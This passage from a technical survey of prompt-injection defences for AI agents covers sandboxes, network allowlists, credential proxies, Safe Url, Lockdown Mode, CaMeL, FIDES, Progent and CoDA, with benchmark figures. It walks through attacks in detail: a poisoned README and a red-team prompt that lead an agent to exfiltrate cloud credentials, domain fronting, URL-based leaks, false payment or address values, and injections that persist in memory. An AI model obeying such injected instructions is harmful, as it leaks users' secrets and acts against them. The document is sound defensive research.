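| Operating-system sandbox | Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp | the kernel | a bug in a system call that the rules allow |
| Container | Docker | the kernel | a bug in a system call that the filter allows |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | a small part of the kernel, used only through gVisor | usually a bug in gVisor and another in the host's kernel |
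| Virtual machine | QEMU, Firecracker | the hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | a bug in that software or in the hardware |

The order of the last two is debatable, as Anthropic rates both as excellent when correctly set up. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that code for simulating devices can be more complex than a system call, so virtual hardware doesn't automatically make a system safer. gVisor's developers have an interest in that conclusion, but Agache and colleagues also describe the size of this software as a weakness of virtual machines. Neither mechanism reliably stops side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the behaviour of shared hardware.

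For prompt injection, the policy usually matters more than the strength of the mechanism. An agent doesn't need a kernel bug to read a file of passwords if the policy lets it read that file. The same gVisor document warns that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

### Files

Containers and virtual machines start with their own files, and the operator mounts, or connects, the host folders the agent needs. A read-only mount suits an agent that reviews code. If the agent has to write, the operator can give it a temporary folder that is deleted afterwards, or an overlay that records its changes separately until somebody approves them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, has a mode that lets it edit files but not delete them. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow each link before it checks the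 path, as Anthropic points out.

An agent with read-only access can still read secrets. Software projects often contain settings files with database passwords or access keys, so Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

Write access can give an agent more power than its policy appears to allow, because other programs run or load some of the files in a project folder. For example, Git, a version-control program, runs scripts called hooks when a developer saves changes, and coding agents load their settings and tool lists from the project. When its sandbox is on, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, protects such files even in writable folders. OpenAI's Codex also keeps Git's folder and its own configuration folders read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

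This protection can have gaps. Anthropic publishes its sandbox software separately as the sandbox runtime, which can enclose all of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that on Linux the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch. The list doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later in the session, so Anthropic tells users to review anything created during an unattended run.

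### Network access

The simplest network policy is to allow no connections. On Linux, a sandbox can do this by giving the process a network namespace with no link to the outside. Most agents need some access, for instance to download software packages, so the sandbox directs their traffic to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to hosts on an allowlist. Programs that ignore the proxy, as database clients often do, can't connect at all, which is inconvenient but ensures that they can't bypass the allowlist.

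By default, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks only the host name that the program gives, because most web traffic is encrypted and the proxy does not decrypt it. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to name a permitted host while reaching a different one through shared web infrastructure, a technique called domain fronting. A company can prevent this with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it must then manage the certificates this requires.

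An attacker who controls a host name's address record can also point the name at a machine inside the company's network. When users turn on its proxy, Codex refuses names that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI says this lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the address can still change between the check and the connection.

Even an allowlist that works perfectly may permit data theft, because a site from which an agent downloads code may also accept uploads from anyone with an account. After an incident in which data left Cowork through Anthropic's own address, which was on the allowlist, Anthropic concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant". An operator who allows a host allows everything that the host can do with a request, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the list's safety.

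### Credentials

An agent that needs a password or access key can usually use it without seeing it. Anthropic recommends keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy checks the destination and adds the key before forwarding the request. An injected instruction to reveal the key fails because the agent doesn't have it.

Claude Code can do this for programs that require a key. Its sandbox gives them a random placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to hosts that the user has listed for it. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution. If the user forgets to enable decryption, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real key doesn't leak.

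A deceived agent can misuse a key it can't see by asking the proxy for any action that the key permits on an allowed host, such as deleting a repository. Operators therefore also limit what each credential can do and how long it lasts. Cowork leaves the user's own credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a session-only token with fewer rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

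Codex's cloud service runs setup scripts with access to the network and any secrets the developer has configured. It then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before starting the agent. Injected text therefore can't get the agent to reveal those secrets. A malicious software package could still steal them during setup, but that would be a conventional attack that doesn't require deceiving a model.

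### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products differently, depending on where the agent works and whether its users can judge what it is doing.

When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container with temporary files. It can't damage the user's computer because nothing runs there. But Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's folders, which limits the work it can do.

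**A local sandbox with user approvals.** Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. It originally read files freely but asked permission to write, run a command or use the network, on the assumption that developers can read commands. Users soon became less attentive to the requests, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox in which most commands can run without approval.

Anthropic runs Cowork in a local virtual machine because users may not know what a command does, and this boundary doesn't depend on their judgement. The virtual machine contains the folders the user selects and nothing else from the host. However, companies' security software can't monitor what happens inside it, so administrators have to rely on activity logs retrieved afterwards.

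In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could let a command run unprotected. Claude Code does have an outer process that decides whether each command runs in the sandbox, and persuasive text or a careless approval can get it to run a command without protection. But if Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so it couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine.

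Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network hosts the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for code, but Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect the agent to other software such as a database, to the host computer. They run there like any other program the user has installed, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they can reach.

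### How the platforms differ by default

Codex and Claude Code use similar mechanisms, but their default settings differ. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox by default, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. A year ago, it used Landlock instead of bubblewrap on Linux, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. The table describes Claude Code with the sandbox on.

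| Platform | What isolates the agent's code | What that code can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | temporary files for the session |
| Claude Code, local | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | can read almost the whole computer and write to the project folder; new hosts need approval |
| Claude Cowork | virtual machine on the user's computer | folders the user selects; hosts on an allowlist |
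| Claude Code, cloud session | virtual machine that Anthropic manages | the project's repository; hosts on an allowlist |
| Codex, local | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | can write to the project folder; no network |
| Codex, cloud | container that OpenAI manages | no files on the user's computer; no network while the agent works |

Claude Code has broad read access, which includes files that hold credentials unless the user blocks them. Two of its defaults also favour completing work over isolation. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. Administrators can disable both defaults.

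Codex has similar exceptions. If a user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands have unrestricted outbound access. Some developers turn off Codex's own sandbox and rely on a container as the only boundary. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

Users can add their own safeguards. The open-source project Apache Magpie starts Claude Code in a cleaned environment so that the agent doesn't inherit access keys stored in the user's terminal settings. The project's *Secure agent setup* lists the attacks that this setup doesn't stop, including theft of a secret kept inside the project and a malicious tool server that the user has installed. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines or similar isolation, with separate environments for users who must not share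 data.

### A poisoned README, with each boundary on and off

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to set up a project and run its tests. The README's setup instructions include a step that asks the agent to send the developer's cloud access key to an outside server. The key is in a file in the developer's home folder, outside the project. If the model is completely deceived and tries to comply, it still has to read the key and then send it.

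| Boundary in place | Can the agent read the key? | Can it send data to the attacker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | the attacker gets the key |
| Home folder hidden | no | yes | the key is safe, but the project's code and any secrets in it can leave |
| All network access denied | yes | no | the key doesn't reach the attacker during the session |
| Network limited to an allowlist | yes | only through a permitted host | the result depends on what the permitted hosts can do |
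| Key replaced by a placeholder | no, only the placeholder | yes | the attacker gets a useless string, and perhaps the project's code |
| Home folder hidden, network denied and key held outside | no | no | the theft fails |

No single boundary protects everything. Hiding the home folder protects the key but not the project. Denying network access prevents immediate theft, but the agent could copy the key into a project file that the developer later publishes. The key would also enter the model's context, which the harness sends to the model's provider even when the agent's commands have no network access.

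Denying all network access may also make the original task impossible, because the agent probably has to download packages to run the tests. The developer could install them before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud service does, or allow access only to the package site. Allowing the site is more convenient, but security then depends on whether an attacker can receive data through it.

The table assumes that the boundaries surround every tool the agent has. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. A rule that stops those commands from reading a file doesn't stop the agent's file-reading tool, and the sandbox's allowlist doesn't restrict the agent's web-fetching tool. Separate permission rules govern both tools. To get the result in the last row, a developer would have to set those rules too, or run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual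 machine or the sandbox runtime. Even then, the agent needs a connection to its model, so the sandbox must permit that one connection and prevent the agent from using it to send data elsewhere.

Anthropic tested an attack much like this one in February 2026. During an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that rank instructions by source can't stop this attack, because the request came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials file or the outgoing connection would have prevented the theft no matter who made the request.

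### Safe Url

Consumer products can't limit browsing to a short allowlist, because people want their agents to use the whole web. But an agent can leak data just by opening a page. The site's server receives the requested URL and usually records it, so an attacker can try to get the agent to request a URL containing private information. The user may see nothing, for example if the agent is only loading an image.

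OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would click through them. OpenAI's alternative, called Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

1. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses that it finds on public pages.
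2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for it in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

An address that was already public is unlikely to have been built from a user's private data. OpenAI says the same mechanism covers page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

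OpenAI claims only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web page's address. It doesn't promise that the page is truthful or free of harmful instructions and attempts to manipulate the user. If a user approves an unverified link, the protection depends on that user's judgement.

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who tested gpt-4o-mini, reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new check a significant improvement but notes that small leaks through already indexed addresses remain possible. He also worries that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and release features without it.

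### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, the ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, is stricter because it removes features instead of checking each request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as intended for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June.

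When the mode is on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI also turns off agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads, and blocks network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space. Users can still upload files and generate images. Much of the protection comes from removing the features that make ChatGPT an agent, so the mode can't be a universal solution.

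OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, lists several limits:

- The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.
- It leaves memory and conversation sharing unchanged.
- Users can turn it off for a single chat.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app.

Connected apps are the most serious of these exceptions. A read-only app is less likely to send data to an attacker, but it may supply the private data the attacker wants. An app that can write is riskier, especially if outsiders might see what it writes. OpenAI advises administrators to enable a write action only when they are confident that nobody outside a trusted group can see its effects. Who can see them depends on the connected service's sharing settings, which may change after an administrator has checked them.

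OpenAI's announcement says the mode disables features "deterministically", while the help page says it cannot guarantee that no data will leak. These statements are compatible because data could still leak through the features that remain on. OpenAI mentions connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as possible routes. Willison welcomed the mode but observed that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

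### Harms that isolation leaves open

A useful agent has to be able to change something, and an attacker can misuse that access. In the README example, an agent that can't steal the key could still delete the project or insert a security flaw into its code. If a developer accepts the flawed code, it may later run on the company's servers, outside the sandbox and with access to customers' data. OpenAI recommends working on a separate branch in version control, saving changes often and reviewing the agent's edits. These steps make deletion easy to reverse, but a reviewer still has to notice the security flaw. The injected text can also persist if the agent saves it in its memory or project notes, because the harness may load it again in later sessions.

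Isolation also does not prevent false answers. Instructions hidden in a contract can cause an agent with no network access and read-only files to falsely tell a user that the contract has no penalty clause. The harm occurs when the user relies on the answer, so the agent needs access only to the document and the user.

The hardest problem for isolation is the tools that the agent is supposed to use. In the email attack, the harness forwards the inbox through an approved mail service, with the user's authority. Even a perfect virtual machine around the agent's code wouldn't prevent this. The operator could remove the forwarding tool, restrict it to known recipients or require approval for each message, but each limit would also block or slow some legitimate work.

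Payments present the same difficulty, because an agent uses the same tool, bank connection and credential to pay a fraudulent invoice as to pay a real one. A spending cap can limit the loss. To block only the fraudulent payment, the software would also need to track where the account number came from and check whether that source is authorised to choose who gets paid.

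## Guarantees from system design: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A sandbox can't protect an agent whose job is to send email or move money, because it doesn't track why the agent decided to act or where the recipient's details came from. Researchers have therefore added a second boundary inside the agent, between the untrusted text it reads and the decisions it makes.

### Two models and a controller

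*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the actions and stores every untrusted result in a variable. The privileged model receives only the variable's name.

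If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model, which has read neither text, tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

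If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything. Willison allowed the privileged model to receive the quarantined model's answer only when the controller can verify it, such as when the answer is one choice from a fixed list of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use, and a single bug that shows untrusted text to the privileged model would remove its protection. An attacker could also use the summary to deceive the user, for example into pasting private data into a website.

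### CaMeL

Willison's design protects the agent's choice of actions but not the values it uses in them. If the privileged model needs a client's address, the quarantined model has to find it in untrusted text, which can make the quarantined model return a different address. Debenedetti et al. pointed out this gap in a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and their system, CaMeL, addresses it by tracking every value. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that CaMeL was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

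In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model reads only this request. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
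address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It opens the notes and tags them with their source and the people allowed to read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a name and an address. Both inherit the notes' tags.
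3. It fetches the document, which gets tags of its own.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the tags against the policy for the email tool. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL, each policy is a Python function that the interpreter runs just before the tool call. The check doesn't use a model. The table shows what happens if an attacker can edit the notes and the policy allows email only to addresses the user already knows.

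| What the attacker adds to the notes | Two models, no policy check | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|
| an instruction to email other files to an outsider | fails, because the program has no such step | fails for the same reason |
| a false address for Bob | the attacker gets the document | the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |
| the name of a different document | Bob gets the wrong document | the same, unless the policy also checks whether Bob may read it |

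Protection against the false address depends on the policy. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help, because the address has the right format and the program runs exactly as the privileged model planned. If a developer classed the notes as trusted because they are in the user's own drive, the document could go to the attacker without warning. Even with a good policy, the user has to recognise that the address is false when the interpreter prompts them.

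The design can also improve privacy. Finding an address in a text is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's computer could do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then see only the user's request.

### How labels combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) formalised it for agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and built a system called FIDES at Microsoft.

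Every piece of data has a label (i, R). The first part, i, is T if the data is trusted and U if it is untrusted. The second part, R, is the set of people allowed to read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i = T only if i₁ and i₂ are both T.

The result is therefore only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read it. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carl may read a trusted report, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read an untrusted email. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Bob and Carl may read it.

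Software can't work out exactly which inputs a language model used to produce a given sentence. FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of everything in its context. This is safe but conservative, because once one untrusted email enters the context, every later decision counts as untrusted.

The labels allow two basic policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and the important values are trusted.
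- Data may leave only if everyone who will receive it belongs to R.

The second policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. An attacker might still get the agent to send an email, but only to someone who was already allowed to read its contents.

Neither policy covers what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent books one of two clinics depending on a confidential diagnosis, the booking reveals something about the diagnosis even if the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues leave this kind of leak out of their guarantee. To prevent it, the system would have to forbid almost every action visible to outsiders after the agent has read something secret.

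### FIDES

The privileged model in CaMeL writes its whole program at the start, while the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time. FIDES shows the planning model a tool result if the result is as trusted as the existing context, and otherwise hides the untrusted parts in variables. The model can read a variable's contents, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

FIDES can also have a quarantined model answer a question about a variable in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A single yes or no is far too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planning model act on it. If the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, FIDES can do this:

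1. It fetches the emails and hides their text in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers whether there is a meeting request.
3. The planning model sees the answer. If it is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details into another variable.
4. The planning model creates the event from that variable without reading the details.

Someone who writes an email can change the answer and the details, which lets them put a false meeting in the calendar, but they can't get the planning model to do anything else.

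Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the benchmark's standard attack. The completion rates below are averages over the four settings. The injection counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, the benchmark scored wrongly.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
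| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, which is the comparison the paper emphasises. It completed 34 points fewer than an agent with no defence. Some of that loss came from the model's mistakes in handling variables. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably lose less.

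The zero in the table is convincing even though the attacks were static, because it follows from the policy. The labels are less convincing because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which required knowing in advance where the attacks would be. A company would have to label its data without that knowledge.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

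FIDES mostly can't complete tasks in which the agent must read untrusted text to find out what to do. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on the data, and 16 of these are in the banking and Slack settings. Li and colleagues counted only six such tasks, probably because they used a narrower definition.

In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The researchers consider this the correct result. The user has let the file's contents determine what the agent does, and the labels can't distinguish a genuine instruction in the file from one an attacker added.

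*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on such a task with the policy checks off. The privileged model wrote a program that looped through the instructions in the file and ran the matching tool for each. The model wrote the program from the user's request alone, as CaMeL requires, but the program let whoever wrote the file control the tools. Two injections succeeded this way. In another category of attacks, 138 of 141 succeeded on one model with the checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its utility collapsed.

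CaMeL's developers had also recorded two successful injections in their own evaluation. One was a payment directed by a document, which they consider outside the system's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same few cases remaining in four separately designed systems and concludes that they mark the limit of information-flow defences in general. It also reports that one system, Randori, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of utility, so a large loss may not be inevitable.

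*SPA* (2026) directly measures how much labels reduce task completion. Its agent makes a plan before reading anything untrusted. Without labels, it completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all on a single banking task. With labels, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29% of the tasks. The software stopped about half of all runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted values.

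AgentDojo probably understates the benefit of labels, which stopped only four attacks in the benchmark and lowered utility by 24 percentage points. Its standard attacks mostly ask for an extra action, which a fixed plan already prevents. Labels matter more against an attacker who changes only a value, such as Bob's address.

Planning in advance becomes much harder when an agent operates a graphical interface. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's approach to such tasks. The average plan for AgentDojo has 4.9 tool calls and 52 lines of code, while the paper's full method for computer use needed 41 calls and 213 lines, because the planning model has to allow for screens it hasn't seen. Weaker models left out the steps for unexpected screens. GPT-5, the best of nine planning models, completed 12 of the 17 tasks in a subset.

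A user can also approve actions that the policy would block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, points out that many real agents already ask for approval before any consequential action. It argues that comparing FIDES, working alone, with an undefended agent is unfair because the undefended agent would need constant supervision in practice. It proposes measuring how many approvals an agent needs to complete its tasks.

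The agent Prudentia takes security policies into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action, so a user can endorse an email containing ten tasks once rather than approve ten tool calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and without any approvals it completed up to 9% more tasks.

These figures come from tests without attacks, in which the researchers assumed that the user would approve whatever the agent asked. Endorsement is riskier during an attack, because a user who skims the email and misses one malicious item among the ten approves it with the rest and won't get another chance to stop it.

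In 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations published a set of secure agent designs and acknowledged this limitation. The designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Such designs can be very secure, but they give up some of the generality that a universal solution would require.

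### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent's model read untrusted text but restricts what the agent can do afterwards. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and the values passed to them, such as a rule that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. Software checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since an injection could influence these proposals, ordinary software checks each one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion otherwise. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tells the two apart by looking for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. Narrowings take effect automatically, but expansions need approval. The researchers call this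 guarantee monotonic confinement.

In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to carry out the tasks in an email she has sent herself:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to her Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up her Slack name and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
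3. The agent looks up her Slack name, and the new policy allows Slack messages only to that name. This is a narrowing.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox. No rule allows the agent to send email, and adding one would be an expansion.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility about the same. In that test, the software approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore gave no protection, and the improvement came entirely from the quality of the policies the model wrote. The first policy alone, with no later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

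Progent reduces utility less than FIDES does because its guarantee is weaker. It limits which actions the agent can take but doesn't track why the agent takes them, so an attacker can use any action that the policy allows. After step 2, the agent may send a Slack message to anyone. If an attacker could alter the result of the lookup in step 3, the policy would narrow to the attacker's name, and the software would accept the change automatically. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as one that makes an agent prefer a particular product.

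### Enforcing a policy while the model writes

A policy check usually happens after the model has written a tool call. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, enforce the policy during writing. Their method, CoDA, uses diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and refine the whole sequence over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. At each step:

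1. The model estimates the probability of every possible token at every position.
2. The software takes the most likely token at each position as a draft and finds the tool names, recipients and other restricted fields in it.
3. It suppresses tokens that would put a forbidden value in those fields, and otherwise stays as close as it can to the model's own probabilities.
4. The next refinement starts from the corrected probabilities.

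The software has to treat each value as a whole. If the policy allows "Alice" and "Bob" and the model splits them into "Al-ice" and "B-ob", allowing the pieces separately would also permit "Al-ob".

Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo with two diffusion models and an adaptive attacker allowed 100 attempts per scenario. When people had checked and revised the policies for each task, no attack succeeded. Utility under attack fell moderately in the banking setting, stayed about the same in the Slack and office settings, and rose in the travel setting. When a language model had written the policies from the user's request, attackers succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none of the others.

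The result for hand-checked policies shows that the enforcement works. It is weaker evidence about real use, because the researchers revised some of those policies after testing them and call them an upper bound. An ordinary check on finished tool calls could enforce many of the same rules. The likely advantage of enforcing them earlier is that the model can produce an allowed call without starting again.

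CoDA also has a gap when a task depends on what the agent reads. In the banking tests, the rule for recipients accepts only accounts that the user has named or that appear in trusted records. If there are no such accounts, the rule switches off. When the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the account number appears only in the invoice, CoDA can restrict the agent to the payment tool but can't check who gets the money.

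### Tool-result parsing

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that removes most untrusted text before it reaches the agent. Before each tool call, a model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. When the result arrives, a model extracts only that data. If the agent needs an address from a contact record, it receives only the address, not the comments field where an attacker might have hidden an instruction.

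This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. In that case, a second module shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the module rejects the text or has the model remove the part that triggered the call.

With both modules, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo was below 1% on three open-weight models, with moderate utility. The attacks were three fixed templates, and the method offers no guarantee, because the model that extracts the data reads the untrusted text, which can corrupt its output. Yu and colleagues argue that an injected instruction can't satisfy the required format, which is true of a sentence in a date field but not of a false email address in an email field. The second module would also treat a legitimate list of tasks as an attack, since the list is supposed to trigger tool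 calls.

### Who writes the policies

The guarantees in these systems are only as good as their policies. CaMeL's developers say they have not solved prompt injection, partly because users have to write and maintain the policies. They also worry that users will stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself.

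A language model can write policies quickly and cheaply. In the CoDA tests, it took five to nine seconds per task on average, and policies for all 97 AgentDojo tasks cost $0.77 to $3.86, depending on the model. An attacker can't influence a policy if the model writes it before reading any untrusted text. But the model may still allow too much, as in the banking tests, and it can't name a recipient that the user hasn't mentioned.

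Companies could instead derive policies from documents they already have. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) builds a profile of each agent from the company's rules, the responsibilities of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the company's rules come first and the developer's configuration last. The profile lists the tasks, tools and data the agent is permitted, and what it must refuse to do.

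Copty and colleagues use the profile to help detectors judge whether a request or action fits the agent's purpose. On their own benchmark, which sorts requests into four classes from benign to malicious, the profile raised macro-F1, a score that weights each class equally, from 45% to 79%. That is a large improvement, but the detector still makes too many errors to serve as a security boundary. The profile might be more useful as a draft for fixed rules, which an administrator could correct once and software could then enforce. Even a complete profile would establish only that an accounting agent may pay suppliers, not whether a particular invoice is real.

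### False content in answers

Separation protects actions better than it protects information. In FIDES, instructions in an email can cause the quarantined model to produce an empty or misleading summary. The planning model then sends that summary to the right person, as the user asked. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside email.

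FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless by default, and Progent treats attacks that affect only text as out of scope. These choices are reasonable if the main concern is unauthorised tool calls, but, like a sandbox, they leave users exposed to false answers.

The system tracks which parts of an answer came from untrusted sources, so it could at least label them to help the user judge the answer. The labels wouldn't help much, though, if most of what an agent reads comes from outside, because nearly every answer would have them.

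### Injections that persist in memory

An injection that an agent saves in its memory can outlast both the conversation and the attacker's web page. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Zombie Agents*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the first stage, an agent read a hostile page during an ordinary task and saved part of the page in its memory. In the second, the agent worked on unrelated tasks, and the researchers counted how often it carried out the attacker's instruction.

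The way the agent stored its memories strongly affected how often attacks succeeded. They succeeded about 77% of the time when it kept a word-for-word record, but only between about 3% and 15% of the time when it rewrote its experiences as short lessons, because rewriting often removed the injected text. In the remaining cases, the agent had turned the attacker's instruction into a rule of its own. In agents that kept only their most recent history, text designed to persist stayed in memory throughout the test, while newer text replaced ordinary injections.

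The researchers chose tasks that led agents to the hostile page, including 300 for agents with a searchable memory. The rates therefore show what can happen once an attacker has reached an agent's memory, but not how often that happens in practice.

Saved text is a particular risk for designs based on separation if the memory doesn't keep the text's labels. A note that the agent copied from a hostile page on Monday could enter the context on Friday as the agent's own trusted knowledge, and the privileged model would read it while planning. The formal rules in FIDES would prevent this, because anything a tool writes to storage takes on the labels of the data it came from. *SPA* tested labels over several consecutive requests and found that attack success stayed near zero.

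Keeping the labels makes the agent less useful, as *SPA* also found when plans were rejected. An agent that reads outside text every day will gradually fill its memory with untrusted notes. If it loads them into its context, it loses permission to act. If the system hides them in variables, the planning model can't learn from them, and that learning was the reason for giving the agent a memory.

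## What deployed agents have shown: usage data and reported failures

Researchers' experiments test the attacks they have thought of, and a guarantee covers only the routes its designers considered. Products in daily use also fail in ways nobody thought to test. Claude Code, for example, could run a stranger's commands while starting up, before asking the user whether to trust the project.

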